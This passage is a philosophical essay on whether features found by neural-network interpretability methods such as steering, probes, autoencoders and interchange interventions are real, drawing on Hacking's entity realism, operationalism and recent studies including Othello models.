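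A more serious problem is that steering sometimes produced a related concept instead of the intended one. At strength 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, but hot tea at strengths 6 and 8, by which point the grammar was starting to break down. A feature for pigeons "and airborne topics" produced the American robin. Each result is a single short completion, and the model's output is partly random, so the soccer answer may be due to chance. Ronge and colleagues also say that they lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so their examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are.

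### Steering compared with asking

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured success more systematically. They tried to make four small language models mention one of ten topics, such as chess, snow or yoga, while completing 210 open-ended prompts. A steering attempt succeeded if the word appeared, and another model scored how coherent the text was. The methods included autoencoders, probes, steering vectors and the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state into words using the network's own output matrix.

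Every method did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. The logit lens and a refined version of it succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping the text close to its normal coherence, and most of the other methods did much worse. Under strong steering, the models repeated themselves or wrote nonsense, such as that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim". A separate benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) had similar results. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well steering works on current ones.

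How steering compares with prompting matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it matters less to whether the model's internal features are real. A feature can affect the model's output even if steering it is a clumsier way to change that output than prompting.

The probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy, even on new sentences, but steering with them worked poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had often learned a correlation in the training sentences instead of the topic. They also found that autoencoders and the logit lens pushed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions for the same topic, even when both succeeded.

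If the network had just one "yoga" variable, two successful ways of changing it should push in similar directions. There may instead be two variables. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that autoencoders pick up what the text so far has been about, while the logit lens picks up which word is likely to come next. Both could be real, but then "the yoga feature" is a bad description of either. This case doesn't support Hacking's argument from agreement between microscopes, because two instruments aimed at the same thing gave different results.

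### When the mapping does the work

Some researchers look for a whole algorithm inside a network, not just a single feature. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) describes patching, autoencoders and steering in a common framework for this search. A researcher proposes an algorithm, pairs its variables with parts of the network, and tests whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

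The usual test is the interchange intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as running the system on one input, saving the value of a variable, and inserting that value during a run on another input. For example, suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. The proposed algorithm starts by checking whether the first pair is equal. For A, A, B, B, both pairs are equal and the answer is "yes". For A, C, B, B, the first pair is unequal. If the researcher inserts that "unequal" into the run on A, A, B, B, the algorithm answers "no". If the researcher has found the part of the network that represents whether the first pair is equal, the same swap there should also produce "no".

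The relevant part is rarely a neat group of units, so researchers train a mapping that rearranges the activations before the swap and reverses the rearrangement afterwards. Most use a linear mapping, in effect a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping need not be linear, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm for a task that the network solves. The proof's main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

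If every input leaves a different pattern in the network, a sufficiently powerful mapping can recover the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's variable from it. If each answer has at least one pattern that produces it, the mapping can also supply one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping itself then implements the algorithm, regardless of how the network works.

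Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. With a powerful mapping, an untrained network matched the algorithm for comparing pairs in over 80% of swaps. For the task of working out who received the mango, the researchers matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to two small trained models that had never learned the task. Since the method finds the algorithm even in networks with random weights, a match found this way is not evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

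The test is harder to pass if the mapping must be linear or must work on new cases. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. When Sutter and colleagues tested a powerful mapping on names absent from its training data, it mostly failed. They lean towards linear mappings but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. A match is therefore good evidence only if the mapping is simple, works on new cases and fails on an untrained network.

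The original Othello edits relied on non-linear probes, which might have computed some of the board state themselves rather than reading it from the network. A comparison with an untrained network reduced that worry, and the later finding that a linear probe is enough reduced it further.

Even then, a circuit, or set of components, that accounts for a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues found that several different circuits can account for the same behaviour equally well.

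### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state which level of Pearl's hierarchy their evidence reaches and make no claim above it. A probe gives observational evidence, while steering gives interventional evidence and identifies what they call a "control handle". When steering along a direction makes a model's answers more honest, researchers may conclude that the model represents honesty. That conclusion treats the direction as a variable in the model's own calculation, which requires further evidence, for instance that the direction works on new kinds of text, affects little else, and combines as expected with the rest of the calculation.

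They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The figure is rough because it depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

The proposal is sensible, but its top level, counterfactual claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt, is easier to reach in a network than in medicine. An engineer, unlike a doctor, can run the same case again with one activation changed and, if the model picks words at random, with the same random choices. The output then shows what the model would have done with that change, although Joshi and colleagues say such claims are largely unverifiable. It is harder to decide which change to the activations amounts to "the same model without the concept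 of deception", and that again raises the question of whether the feature has been correctly identified.

### Effect, use and reference

The sentence "we can steer it, so it is real" can express three claims, which need different evidence. It can mean that a direction affects the output, that the network itself uses that direction as a variable, or, most ambitiously, that the direction stands for something in the world.

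Steering establishes that a direction affects the output, but this is a weak result. If a network's score for a word is a weighted sum of its activations, about half of all possible directions will raise that score at least slightly. Some of those directions may play no part in what the network normally does. As an invented example, suppose the score for "coffee" is

$$s = h_1 + h_2$$

where $h_1$ is 1 for texts about coffee and 0 for others, and $h_2$ is 0 for every text the network ever meets. Adding 1 to $h_2$ raises the score as much as adding 1 to $h_1$ does, though the network has never used $h_2$ for anything. Setting each of them to zero on a text about coffee reveals the difference, because the score falls from 1 to 0 without $h_1$ and stays at 1 without $h_2$.

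Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on autoencoder features reports that researchers often steer at five to ten times a feature's typical activation. Steering this strongly may force the network into states that it never enters by itself. Removing a feature is a better test of whether the network uses it, although backup components can hide the effect.

Under Hacking's criterion, researchers must not only produce an effect with an entity but also use it to investigate something else. Most steering experiments so far test only the feature itself, for example by showing that turning up a coffee feature makes the model write about coffee. Thomson was at a similar stage in 1897, when he was measuring the properties of electrons and not yet using them to study other things.

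Li and colleagues went further in their Othello work, using their edits to study how the network chooses moves. They changed one square at a time and recorded how much the network's preference for a given move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were the ones that make the move legal. They were using the board state as a tool to study a less well-understood part of the network. This is the kind of use Hacking had in mind, but success with one board game falls far short of the regular success with many kinds of device that he required for electrons.

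Researchers can begin to do something similar with language models. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet completed the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", features for Bryant, Los Angeles, California and capitals all became active. Ronge and colleagues point out that this shows the features were active, not that they interacted. A researcher could learn more by replacing the activity for California with that for Texas and checking whether the answer changes from Sacramento to Austin. The swap would use one feature to find out how that feature affects the rest of the model.

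Steering changes a network's text but nothing outside the network, so it does not show whether a feature stands for something in the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether language models represent facts about real things or only the way words are distributed. A feature that responds to the word "coffee" in several languages could represent either. Othello is again the clearer case because the moves determine the position, so researchers can check the network's internal state against it. When they insert a false board, the network predicts moves that suit that board. The internal state can therefore be wrong, as any representation must be able to be.

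By Hacking's standard, the best evidence that a feature stands for something outside the network would be that people had used the feature to learn about that thing. Joshi and colleagues mention a study by Schut and colleagues (2023) in which chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts extracted from a chess-playing system. If the improvement shows up in ordinary games, the concepts are about chess and not only about the system. Rachel's planned test of a simulated fly's cue on real flies would provide the same kind of evidence.

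### Features as quasi-particles

People can manipulate holes in a semiconductor, even though a hole is only the combined behaviour of other things. In a network, those other things are the weights and activations, all of which engineers can list. A feature can therefore be at most what a hole is, a compact description of many parts acting together. Physicists can use their theory of solids to work out when it is safe to talk of holes, but nobody has a comparable theory of networks that would have predicted the steering strength at which a coffee feature starts to produce tea.

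Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, defends Hacking against such objections by reading him as a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, which does not treat knowledge as accurate representation. That reading makes it easier to accept holes and features as real, but it also makes unreliable steering count directly against a feature, because reliable use is the only support for the claim that the feature is real.

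Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether a description of it saves space. A single direction with a short label can pass by summarising how a model responds to thousands of texts, but a complete set of features can take up more space than the model itself. Ronge and colleagues used 32 autoencoders, each with an encoder and a decoder of 4,096 × 32,768 weights apiece. Together they contain about 8.6 billion numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model they describe.

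### What a feature label means

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed operationalism, the view that a scientific concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it, so that length is whatever a ruler measures. On this view, "the deception feature" means the direction a certain autoencoder returned that is active on texts people call deceptive. An operationalist who uses the label is not claiming anything about what the model is doing, and if a second autoencoder returns a different direction, the label then has two different meanings.

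A realist takes a feature's label to refer to something that was in the model before anyone looked for it, so if two methods disagree about the same feature, at least one of them is wrong. Mechanistic Validity favours a moderate realism, on which the structures are real and the instruments fallible. But its verdict on most autoencoder features is closer to what an operationalist would expect. When researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, they get a largely different set of features, and only the strongest reappear. Many features may therefore belong to the autoencoder and not to the model. The usual evidence for a label is also circular, since researchers cite the same texts that the label came from.

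Researchers want to predict how a model will behave on texts they have not tried, but under operationalism a label only records past measurements and so gives no basis for prediction. The same problem affects the pragmatic approach of Neel Nanda, who would judge interpretability by its practical results even when understanding is partial. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts this approach with Leo Gao's more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, in the hope that deeper understanding will carry over to new models. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical test is informative about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on one narrow test, though varied tests can rule out many such explanations even if nobody has settled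 what the feature is.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. It instead offers a no-miracles argument that the success of explanations that mention features is a reason to believe the features are real. As with theories and networks, the argument depends on how often false explanations succeed. Sutter and colleagues' results with untrained networks show that false explanations can succeed nearly always if the method is flexible enough.

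The realist's case is strongest where several independent lines of evidence agree. An induction head, for example, is a component that lets a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the last place where the current word appeared and attending to the word that came next. Researchers can recognise it by its attention pattern and by its dependence on a particular component in an earlier layer. They can also use it to predict how the model will handle repeated text and when the model's error will drop suddenly during training. Any of these checks could have failed, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the induction head is a product of one method.

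The deception feature has no such support yet. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the model really represents it or whether it is a "useful fiction" that helps people predict and steer the model. In Vaihinger's terms it is a hypothesis rather than a fiction, because its users do not know that it is false. Researchers can test it by checking whether the feature stays inactive during sarcasm and novels, and whether removing it makes a model less deceptive without making it worse at other things. If the feature failed those tests and engineers kept using it because it still picked out dangerous answers, it would become a fiction.
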